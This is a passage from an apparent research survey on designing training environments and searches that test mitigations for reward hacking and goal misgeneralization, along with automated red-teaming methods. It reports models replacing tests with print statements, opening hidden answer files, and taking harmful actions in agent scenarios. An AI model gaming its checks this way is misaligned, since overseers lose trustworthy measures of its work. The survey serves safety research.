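Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* to write dilemmas for AI agents in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. The critic scores how sharp the conflict is, and a rewriter revises the story until the score is high enough. The generator then adds evidence, such as logs and emails, and six tools for the agent, three of them harmful. The critic checks that the story, evidence and tools are consistent with each other.

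This produced 16 scenarios. Eight of the ten models tested took the harmful action in more than 65% of runs, but the researchers chose high-pressure settings to bring out as much misbehaviour as possible. When they stated the agent's goal less explicitly, the rate fell from 70.3% to 44.2%. A critic that rewards sharp conflict also seems likely to push every scenario towards the same kind of dilemma.

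Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, found that asking for a complete scenario in a single prompt gave shallow stories that followed a few patterns, even at higher randomness settings. They attribute this to the number of requirements in the prompt, which lowered the quality of the writing. Flaws were also hard to fix, because each part of the story depended on the others. *AutoGym* reports a related problem with tasks written in one pass, which are generally easy enough for models of the same class to solve.

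Chen and colleagues built scenarios in stages. The generator first picks the agent's role, a problem, some facts that might tempt the agent, one safe action and one harmful action. Then it adds background, messages and tools. A filter compares the backgrounds and drops near-duplicates. A language-model judge rejects any scenario that is unrealistic, incoherent or openly harmful. It also rejects scenarios where the agent can't see the tempting facts or the tools are broken.

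The filters kept 1,396 of 2,500 scenarios in a small batch (56%) and 8,720 of 20,000 in a large one (44%). The lower share in the large batch could mean that the generator had started to repeat itself, although that batch also covered more kinds of harm.

### Checks before training

An environment can look fine and still give no information about a mitigation. Checks that need no training are best done first, because even the small models in *SimHack* took about 28 GPU hours per training run.

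The task has to be solvable. For example, a generated web shop that asks the agent to refund an order but has no working refund page fails this check, and a reference solution would expose the fault. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that such tests are hard to apply when a neural network generates the environment as images or video.

The loophole also has to be reachable. The simplest test is to write the exploit, run it and see whether it earns the reward. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, an automated attacker labelled 14 coding tasks hackable, but three of them fail this test because they accepted only the correct fix. Reachability can also depend on the model. Roth and colleagues hid the answer to a Wordle game at different depths in the file system, and Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened it unless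 the prompt told them where it was.

The version with the location in the prompt fails a different check, which requires that the instructions not invite the hack. Both models opened the file every time, but there is no way to tell whether they were cheating or following what looked like a helpful hint.

Hacking should be rare before training and clearly detectable after training without the mitigation. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, allowed two small models to rewrite the tests for their programs but never told them to. The models tried this in many answers from the first step, but most attempts failed because their own programs couldn't pass the new tests. After about 25 steps, they had learned to replace the tests with harmless print statements. This environment doesn't meet the two conditions if the failure measure counts attempts, but it can if the measure counts only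 successful hacks.

The opposite problem appears in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which studies language-model judges that wrongly reward certain patterns. Because the starting model rarely produced these patterns, ordinary control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps, and even an ineffective mitigation would have looked perfect.

The same work offers a way to screen loopholes before training. It combines how often the judge wrongly accepts a pattern with how often the model already produces it. In three of four runs with one pattern blocked, this combined measure predicted which pattern the model would exploit. The judge's error rate alone did not predict it in any of the four.

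Researchers can also tune an environment until it passes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tunes its six toy environments so that training without a mitigation ends in frequent hacking, which is reasonable. It also tunes them so that penalties fail to stop the hacks the monitor can't detect, so they are unsuitable for judging how well penalties work in general.

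Finally, the model has to be able to improve at the task without using the loophole. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on several kinds of task and tested it on related ones. Its accuracy on games rose from 0% to only 3.3%, so a loophole planted in those games would be almost the only source of reward. Arithmetic leaves little room for improvement because the model already scored 89.7% before training.

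In Wu and Tang's experiments, both models ended up rewriting the tests when the problems were medium and hard. When the problems were easy and medium, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer of them, still turned to hacking. An environment can therefore pass the check with one base model and fail it with another. Researchers should repeat the checks whenever they change the model.

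### Test suites and training environments

Thaman, Chen and colleagues, and Roth and colleagues built their suites to test finished models. Turning one into a training environment requires more than running reinforcement learning on it.

First, the hack has to increase the model's reward. In the TextArena games, opening the hidden solution reliably helped models win. Models couldn't turn some of the bugs into wins, so training would be unlikely to reinforce exploiting them. The scenarios by Chen and colleagues have a judge that detects harm but no reward that harmful behavior would increase, so someone would have to design one.

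Training also needs far more attempts than testing. The 2,225 runs in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* cost about $2,500, or $1.12 each. At that price, the 102,000 answers in one of the medical training runs by Wong, Engels and Nanda would cost about $115,000. Thaman's tasks cost $5 to $50 per attempt. A small open model would be much cheaper to run, but it may be too weak to make honest progress on these tasks. Repeating 89 fixed tasks thousands of times would also let a model memorize the answers, whereas a generator can keep producing new tasks.

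The environments that researchers actually train in are mostly simpler. Wu and Tang, *SimHack*, and Wong and colleagues all used short programming problems with a loophole in the tests. An easy next step would be to plant hidden solutions in the *RLVE* or *REASONING GYM* tasks, which already have unlimited levels, adjustable difficulty and checkers for the true reward.

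## Choosing environments by regret to expose goal misgeneralization

A generator can supply as many levels as training needs, but in most of them, pursuing a similar goal may earn as much reward as pursuing the intended one. If the coin in CoinRun is at the right-hand end of every level, for example, running right earns as much reward as fetching the coin. Only levels with the coin elsewhere distinguish the two goals, and random generation may produce very few of them. Unsupervised environment design methods search for useful levels automatically during training, and some are good at finding levels of this kind.

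*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. An algorithm called the adversary sets these parameters based on the current policy, the policy trains on the resulting levels, and the process repeats. In the simplest version, called domain randomization, the parameters are drawn at random and don't depend on the policy. Other versions differ mainly in the score that the adversary maximizes.

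### Regret, and why low reward is a poor target

An obvious choice is to look for levels where the agent earns as little as possible. The trouble is that every agent earns least on levels that nobody can solve. Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with the best possible policy on the same level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a single level, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns there under the reward function $R$, with later rewards slightly discounted. The numbers below are invented, for a mouse that earns up to 1 for reaching cheese.

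| Level | Best possible reward | Mouse's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in plain sight | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheese behind a long wall | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cheese walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises reward picks the walled-in cheese, where the mouse can learn nothing, whereas one that maximises regret picks the long wall, where the mouse has the most to gain. In maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a reward-minimising adversary filled about 80% of its store of levels with unsolvable mazes for most training mixes, although only about 18% of ordinary generated mazes were unsolvable. The resulting policies did badly even on ordinary levels.

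Training against a regret-maximising adversary aims at the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} G^R(\pi;\theta)$$

This objective, called minimax regret, can favor a different policy than average reward does, even when every level is solvable. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 75 on each of five levels, and any score of 75 or more counts as a success. Five riskier policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. The risky policies have the higher average, 80 to 75, but their worst regret is 100 and the safe policy's is 25, so minimax regret selects the safe policy, which never fails. A policy with the wrong goal resembles the risky ones because it does very well on most levels and fails completely on a few.

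### PAIRED, prioritized level replay and ACCEL

Computing regret requires the best possible reward, which is usually unknown. The main algorithms differ in how they estimate regret and in where they get their levels.

PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, is the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed. It trains two agents alongside the adversary:

1. The adversary builds a level.
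2. The protagonist (the agent that the developer wants to train) and a second agent, the antagonist, each play it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this difference, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

If a level is impossible, both agents score zero and the adversary gains nothing. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Levels therefore tend to start simple and become harder as the protagonist improves.

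The researchers proved that the protagonist ends up with a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and if the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist. Training may never reach such a point. PAIRED agents solved an unfamiliar maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained with domain randomization. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did.

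The estimate depends on how good the antagonist is. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that in a car-racing game PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. The way the adversary builds levels also matters. When Dennis and colleagues had the adversary fill in the maze square by square, the agents learned to solve only mazes with paths of about 2 steps, instead of 15. They suspect that the adversary's early, random mazes were mostly impossible to solve, which left the agents nothing to learn from. Anyone building a regret-based search should probably check first that random settings often give solvable levels.

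Jiang and colleagues replaced the antagonist and the learned adversary with a buffer, a fixed-size store of levels. At each iteration, their algorithm, robust prioritized level replay, either generates a random level or replays one from the buffer. It lets the agent play a new level without learning, estimates the regret, and stores the level if the estimate is high enough. When it replays a level, it trains the agent on it and updates the estimate.

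One of its regret estimates, called maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest reward the agent has ever earned on the level and subtracts the reward predicted by its value network. Another, positive value loss, averages how far outcomes exceeded the network's predictions. This second estimate is more biased because its targets depend on the current policy, which may be poor.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, a 2022 paper on a related method, gives the rule for choosing which level to replay. As *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) writes it, the probability is

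$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

$P_S$ favours levels with high estimated regret. $P_C$ favours levels whose estimates are old, because the policy keeps changing and an old estimate may no longer be right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.1.

The agent plays random levels without learning from them because training on them weakens the guarantee, as Jiang and colleagues showed. If rewards lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$ and a share $p$ of training uses replayed levels, worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to $2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and half of the training on random levels, the bound is 1, which is too loose to guarantee anything. When the agent trains only on replayed levels, the excess disappears.

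Replay can only use levels that the generator happens to produce. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which makes a few random changes to a level it has just replayed, such as adding or removing a wall. It then tests the agent on the edited level and stores that level if the estimated regret is high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL gradually built complex mazes. Its agents came close to solving all the held-out mazes, while the typical solve rate for robust prioritized level replay was below 80%.

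The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. This is plausible for mazes, where adding one wall usually changes little. It is less reliable for language model environments, since a few changes to the prompts and messages reversed the effect of model size in the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues.

### When the highest-regret levels teach nothing

A level can have high regret even though the agent can't improve on it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one. A policy that knew which maze it was in would earn 1, but the agent has to guess and averages 0, so its regret is 1 however long it trains.

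Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and regret can't exceed 0.9. The adversary will keep choosing the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. The researchers call this regret stagnation. The policy still satisfies minimax regret, because no policy can get its worst-case regret below 1, but it may be useless in almost every other environment.

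Their remedy is an algorithm called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions):

1. Train against a regret-maximising adversary until regret stops falling.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels this adversary chose.
3. Start a new adversary that can use only levels the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones, and let the policy change only in new situations.
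4. Repeat until the adversaries have covered all the levels.

Each round keeps the first round's worst-case guarantee and can only improve the worst regret on the remaining levels. In practice, the researchers stopped after a few rounds and used a single network that only approximately preserved its earlier behaviour.

One test of ReMiDi used a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The adversary could hide the answer, and doing so made the reward ten times larger. Robust prioritized level replay trained its agent almost entirely on games with hidden answers, where guessing is the best strategy, and the agent then failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent did as well as that agent when the answer was hidden and was always right when it was visible. In a simulated walking task, a four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with ordinary replay.

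These environments were designed to cause stagnation, and the ReMiDi paper says it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that current regret estimates are imperfect, so the adversary doesn't reliably find the worst levels. Better estimates could make stagnation more common. Stagnation could also affect language models. If two users send the same request but want different answers, no model can satisfy both, and an adversary could fill training with such requests. ReMiDi has to know whether a sequence of events could have occurred on earlier levels, which is easy to compute in a small game but much harder in a conversation.

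### Why average reward tolerates the wrong goal

These algorithms were mostly meant to make agents more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether the algorithms also help agents learn the right goal. They compare a true goal, which training rewards, with a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. The proxy goal differs from a proxy reward because training never rewards the proxy goal itself.

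A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true reward by more than $C$. A maze with cheese in the top-left corner doesn't distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere do.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment. The dangerous case is a tiny $\alpha$ and a large $\beta$. Training is never perfect, so the analysis assumes that it may stop at any policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score. Total rewards lie between 0 and 1.

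The first theorem is about maximising average reward. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and falls short of the best true reward there by more than $\beta C$. To see why, take a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training reward satisfies

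$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \geq V^R(\pi^{*};\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - \alpha$$

where $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ is the mix of training levels and $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy. The loss is no larger than $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

The second theorem says that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in deployment. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so one policy could in principle be optimal on every level and have zero regret. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0. For an approximately optimal policy $\pi$,

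$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \leq \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda) \leq 0 + \varepsilon$$

because the deployment mix $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%. If we ignore the discount for slow routes, a mouse that always runs to the corner earns 1 on 99% of levels and 0 on the rest. Its average reward of 0.99 is within the tolerance of the maximum, so training for average reward can stop there. If the cheese is always away from the corner after deployment, the same mouse earns 0.

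This mouse fails under minimax regret because the adversary can choose mazes where the cheese is always elsewhere, and the mouse's regret in those mazes is 1. A policy passes only if its regret is at most 0.02 on every level, so its average regret can't exceed 0.02 under any mix of those levels in deployment.

The danger persists when $\alpha$ is slightly larger than $\varepsilon$. If 3% of levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses 0.03 and fails the test, but a mouse that does so on two-thirds of the distinguishing levels loses 0.02 and passes.

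The first theorem shows that training for average reward can end with the wrong goal, but doesn't predict whether it will. That depends partly on which features the network learns most easily. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and then let them choose between pairs of objects. Their choices generally depended more on shape than colour. Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some preference for the first goal's features, even when the second goal didn't share them. Early training can therefore influence which wrong goal a model learns later, which is another reason to vary the base model in a search.

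### The three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three environments built on 13-by-13 grids.

| Environment | Typical training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal | Distinguishing share at which random sampling worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | About 1% |
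| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is sensible when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing training levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods, robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, and tested the finished policies on distinguishing levels. Each regret-based method used two regret estimates. One subtracts the policy's current average reward from the highest reward seen so far on the level. The other uses a graph algorithm to calculate the best possible reward exactly, which is feasible only because the environments are simple.

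Domain randomization produced goal misgeneralization when the share of distinguishing levels in training was below the values in the table. The policies still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough to prevent this in CoinRun, so the threshold depends on the environment.

The regret-based methods generally needed far fewer distinguishing levels than domain randomization. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a share at which domain randomization failed, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the strongest and stayed robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. Replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest. In most cases, the adversary chose distinguishing levels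 much more often than random sampling did, which fits the theory's explanation.

Longer training only partly made up for a worse choice of levels. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually stopped failing at a share of 0.1% when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares it improved little, and even after 1.5 billion steps it was less robust than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

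The results also depended on how the agent's input represented the level. In the main experiments, the input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to notice. With a single copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. A search could vary the number of copies to make the agent more or less likely to learn the wrong goal.

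ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. The estimate relies on the agent having done well on a level at least once, and an agent rarely opens many of the chests by chance when a level has only three.

Suppose the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has only ever opened one chest on a distinguishing level, and still opens one on average. The estimated regret is 0, although the best policy could open three and the true regret is 2. On an ordinary level it might average two chests and have once opened three, the most its three keys allow, for an estimated regret of 1. The adversary would keep the ordinary level and drop the one that could correct the agent's goal. (These numbers are invented and ignore the discount.)

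The researchers think ACCEL's flexibility made the problem worse. When ACCEL misestimates a level's regret, it can edit that level into many variants, whereas plain replay can only repeat levels the generator produced.

### What the guarantee depends on

Regret can expose a wrong goal only if the level space contains levels where that goal fails. Developers don't need to know the proxy goal in advance, but their generator has to vary the feature that distinguishes it from the intended goal. If the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, replay can't select any. ACCEL had the same problem in the main experiments because its edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys. When its edits could make those changes, ACCEL generalised correctly even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix.

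The generator may not need to cover every case. In another test, the cheese appeared only within a small region around the corner during training, but anywhere in the maze during testing. Some regret-based runs still generalized correctly, while domain randomization did poorly for every size of region. However, some finished policies from the main experiments failed at particular cheese positions, so it's risky to rely on this kind of generalization.

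The second theorem also assumes an adversary that always finds the highest regret. If the adversary can miss the maximum by up to $\eta$, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$. When the agent can't see everything about the level, the guarantee weakens further, by the gap between the unavoidable regret on the worst mix of levels and on the deployment mix. For a choice between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, that gap is 1, which is larger than any possible regret in the ordinary mazes, so the theorem gives no protection in them.

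Regret is still difficult to estimate. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) aims to improve the estimates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments and instead uses learnability, a score that favours levels the agent solves sometimes but not always. Learnability may be a poor choice for finding wrong goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner never solves a maze with cheese elsewhere, so that maze would get a low learnability score even though its regret is as high as possible.

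For text tasks with a reliable checker, such as those in *REASONING GYM*, the best possible reward is often known because every task has a correct answer. Regret is then 1 minus the average reward. But this measure would give the highest scores to problems far beyond the model's ability. Comparing the model with a similar one, as PAIRED does, would avoid that, but it would require training a second model.

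High regret also doesn't always mean serious harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that comparing an agent's performance with the best possible outcome can't separate disappointing results from harmful ones. They propose comparing it with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. Suppose that baseline is a score of 0 on two levels. An agent that scores 60 on the first, where the best possible score is 100, is helpful but has a regret of 40. If it scores −20 on the second, where the best is 10, it does harm but has a regret of only 30. A search for dangerous failures could record performance against this baseline alongside regret.

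### Why regret under a flawed reward misses reward hacking

The theorems assume that the true reward is correct even on rare, distinguishing levels, an assumption that reward hacking violates by definition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that real reward functions may be wrong on such levels.

In some coding tasks, overwriting the tests earns full marks. For these tasks, the table compares regret under the proxy reward with regret under the true reward, again with invented numbers.

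| Task and behaviour | Proxy reward | Proxy regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task; model works honestly and succeeds 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Solvable task; model always overwrites the tests | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Impossible task; model works honestly | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that hacks perfectly has no proxy regret, since no policy could earn more proxy reward. An adversary that computes regret from the proxy reward would therefore miss the tasks where hacking is worst. It would favour impossible tasks with a loophole, where the model can reduce its regret only by learning to hack. Training the model against this adversary could make reward hacking more common.

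Proxy regret can sometimes reveal hacking. In the medical environment built by Wong and colleagues, siding with a mistaken patient earns a proxy reward of 0.5, while the correct answer would earn 1.0. The proxy regret is 0.5 and the true regret is 1, so the adversary would detect part of the problem. It would detect none of it if the hack earned the same proxy reward as the correct answer.

A search can avoid this by training the model on the proxy reward and using the true reward only to decide which environments to try next. Planted loopholes make this practical because the original checker still measures the true reward. Training on the true reward would remove the loophole the experiment is supposed to test.

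### Using the adversary to train or to test

An adversary that chooses levels throughout training to correct the agent's goal is itself a mitigation, and it succeeds if the finished policy pursues the right goal. When the adversary is instead used to test another mitigation, it succeeds if it finds an environment where training goes wrong.

Using one adversary for both purposes in the same run would confound the results. If the adversary keeps changing the levels while researchers test a monitor penalty, the changing levels may themselves teach the model the right goal, and researchers would wrongly credit the penalty. It is safer to choose the environment before training starts and use the same levels in the arm without the penalty.

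An adversary can also search for high-regret levels after training, without updating the policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something similar by hand. They found the blind spots by placing the cheese in 122 positions in one maze and mapping where each policy failed. Like red-teaming, a search after training requires no new training runs but tests only one finished policy.

Their main experiments come closer to a full search. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, applied the regret-based methods as mitigations, and looked for settings where those methods failed. Domain randomization on the same mix was the baseline without a mitigation. Training only on distinguishing levels showed how well an agent could do when the proxy goal offered no advantage, much as a loophole-free control does for reward hacking.

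This was feasible because the agents were small. Each run took between 40 and 110 minutes on one GPU, and the main experiments used about 1,200 GPU hours, enough for at least 650 runs. *SimHack* reports 28 GPU hours per run, and at that rate 650 language model runs would take more than 18,000 GPU hours.

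## Search algorithms when each trial is a training run

Each trial requires several training runs, so a search over language model environments may be limited to about a hundred trials. The search algorithm therefore has to choose trials carefully and stop uninformative ones early.

### The search loop

The loop below searches for environments where a mitigation M fails. It starts with an archive of a few environments built and scored by hand.

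```
while GPU time remains:
    pick an environment from the archive and make an edited copy, θ
    if θ fails a check that needs no training:
        log the reason and start again
    train on θ without M, once per seed
    if the model did not learn the hack:
        log θ as uninformative and start again
    train on a copy of θ without the loophole, once per seed
    if performance on the task did not rise:
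        log θ as unfair and start again
    train on θ with M, once per seed
    score θ by comparing hacking with and without M
    log the score and every run
    find the cell for this kind of environment
    if the cell is empty or θ beats its occupant:
        store θ in the cell
return the archive and the log
```

The run without M comes first because the other runs are worthless if the model never learns the hack. One way to score the difference is by the share of learned hacking that survives the mitigation:

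$$q(\theta) = \frac{F_M - F_0}{F_{\text{none}} - F_0}$$

$F_M$ and $F_{\text{none}}$ are the average hacking rates after training with and without M, and $F_0$ is the rate before training. Suppose the model never hacks before training. If M reduces hacking from 80% to 5%, $q$ is 0.06, and if M reduces it only to 60%, $q$ is 0.75. An environment where the model hacks 3% of the time whether or not it was trained with M would get a $q$ of 1, so the loop discards uninformative environments before it calculates scores.

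A mitigation that stops the model from learning anything gets a $q$ of 0, so the loop should also record how well the model does the task. The log matters as much as the archive, because ten failures in 12 valid environments would be much stronger evidence against a mitigation than ten in 100, and the archive alone doesn't show which occurred.

### What 100 environments cost

In the coding environment built by Wong, Engels and Nanda, a run took about 3 hours on four H200 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. With three arms and three seeds, 100 environments need 900 runs:

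$$100 \times 3 \times 3 \times 12 = 10{,}800 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

Some of their runs used five GPUs instead of four, took about 3.5 hours and cost about $60, or roughly $3.40 per GPU-hour. At that price, the search would cost about $37,000. The whole original project cost much less. In *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, Wong lists $7,025 for renting GPUs and $884 for a language model used as a monitor.

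A few research groups could already pay for such a search. The 325 runs in *SimHack* took about 9,000 GPU-hours, though on older A100 chips. But three seeds is low. *Shallow Beliefs* uses four or five runs per condition. Five seeds would raise the search's total to 18,000 GPU-hours, and ten would raise it to 36,000.

The search also takes a long time, because the loop uses the result of each trial to propose the next. With 36 GPUs, all nine runs for an environment can happen at once, so testing 100 environments one after another takes 300 hours, or 12.5 days. Running the three arms in sequence, as the loop does, saves GPU time whenever an environment drops out early, but can triple the wait. Testing ten environments in parallel shortens the wait, but the algorithm must then propose each environment in a batch without the results from the other nine.

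### Keeping one environment of each kind

Most ideas for the proposal step come from automated red-teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model writes test questions, a fixed target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey, describes automated red-teaming as a search with a set of possible states, a goal, and operations that turn one state into another. In a search over environments, the states are environments, the goal is a high failure measure, and the operations are edits such as changing the model's role or making the tasks harder.

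Searches guided by a single score tend to keep finding the same thing. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a harmfulness score can repeatedly select one effective family of attacks. An environment search might similarly use all its training runs on variations of one leaked test file.

MAP-Elites is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind. The user chooses a few features and divides their ranges to form a grid. The algorithm picks a stored solution at random, changes it slightly, scores the result and uses its features to find its cell. It keeps the new solution if the cell is empty or if the new solution scores higher than the one already there. A mediocre solution can therefore survive if it is the best of its kind, and its descendants may be better.

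*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) applied MAP-Elites to prompts for three fixed language models. The grid had 625 cells, based on how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority it claims. Each search began with 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 iterations, and judge models scored the replies for harm from 0 to 1. For Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites found prompts scoring above 0.5 in 370 cells, compared with 291 for the best rival method and 30 for random search. For GPT-OSS-20B, it filled fewer cells than a rival method (227 against 395), but more of them scored above 0.5 (146 against 73). GPT-5-Mini had no cells above 0.5, but its scores averaged 0.47 and peaked at 0.50, so that result depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

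*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) comes closer to an environment search by storing game levels instead of prompts. Its method, MADRID, looks for football situations in which a trained policy, TiZero, has high regret compared with a reference policy. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and keeps a separate grid for each reference policy. One weakness it found involved offsides. TiZero stays fixed, so MADRID can test many levels without any training.

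An environment search would need a much smaller grid, because 15,000 trials at 108 GPU-hours per environment would take 1.6 million GPU-hours. A grid of five loophole types and four task difficulty levels has 20 cells, so a budget of 100 trials allows five per cell. The grid should also use features that can be measured before training, so that the search can aim proposals at empty cells. If nobody knows which features matter, the method in *Incremental Speciation* might help, since it groups prompts by text similarity and needs no grid.

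Noise is a bigger problem for environments than for prompts. An environment that scores highly because of one unusual run can keep its cell for the rest of the search. Retraining on that environment with a new seed whenever another environment's score comes close would reduce this problem but require more training runs.

### Looking for failures that are likely

A search for the worst failure can return an environment that no developer would build. Adaptive stress testing, a technique from fields such as autonomous driving and robotics, looks for failures that are likely to happen.

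Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, adapted it to language models. They trained an attacker model to continue ordinary conversations in ways that lead a frozen target model to write something unsafe. The attacker's reward is

$$R = \alpha\, u(s') + \zeta\, u(a, s') + \gamma\, \frac{\log p(a \mid s)}{\text{len}(a)}$$

where $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the attacker's text and $s'$ is the target's reply. A safety classifier supplies $u$, which is higher for less safe text. It scores the reply by itself and together with the attacker's text, since two harmless passages can be harmful in combination. The last term uses the probability that the target would have written $a$ itself, adjusted for length, so it penalises strange text. The weights $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term.

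On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers report a success rate 5.1 times higher than with earlier methods, using text that was 2.1 times as likely. Changing $\gamma$ traded success against likelihood. When they rewarded only unsafe replies, the attacker's text became less natural.

For environments, the equivalent of $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a developer would make a given mistake. No model supplies this probability, but records of real faults could give a rough estimate. *Avalon-M1* reports 305 environment fixes merged during training, despite an audit beforehand, and sorts them by mechanism. Some environments leaked answers, and others contained broken tasks, including 982 in one collection that lacked programs they needed. Faults that get past an audit are good candidates for a search, because other developers will probably miss them too.

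A simple score for an environment would be

$$J(\theta) = q(\theta) + \gamma \log p(\theta)$$

Suppose 90% of the hacking survives M with a loophole that occurs in one environment in 1,000, and 60% survives with a loophole that occurs in one in 20. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and natural logarithms, the scores are 0.21 and 0.30, so the common loophole ranks higher. With $\gamma = 0.05$, they are 0.55 and 0.45, and the rare one ranks higher. No value of $\gamma$ is obviously correct, so it may be better to report the share of hacking that survives and the loophole's frequency separately, and let readers weigh them.

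### Searching over descriptions

A single environment might fail because of an accidental detail. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) addresses the same problem in red-teaming by searching over categories of user queries, each described briefly in plain language, such as queries in Chinese about family roles.

One model proposes a category, and another writes realistic queries that fit it. The target model answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer violates a principle, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour. The category's score combines these ratings. Another model measures how explicitly each query asks for bad behaviour, so the search can focus on surprising failures.

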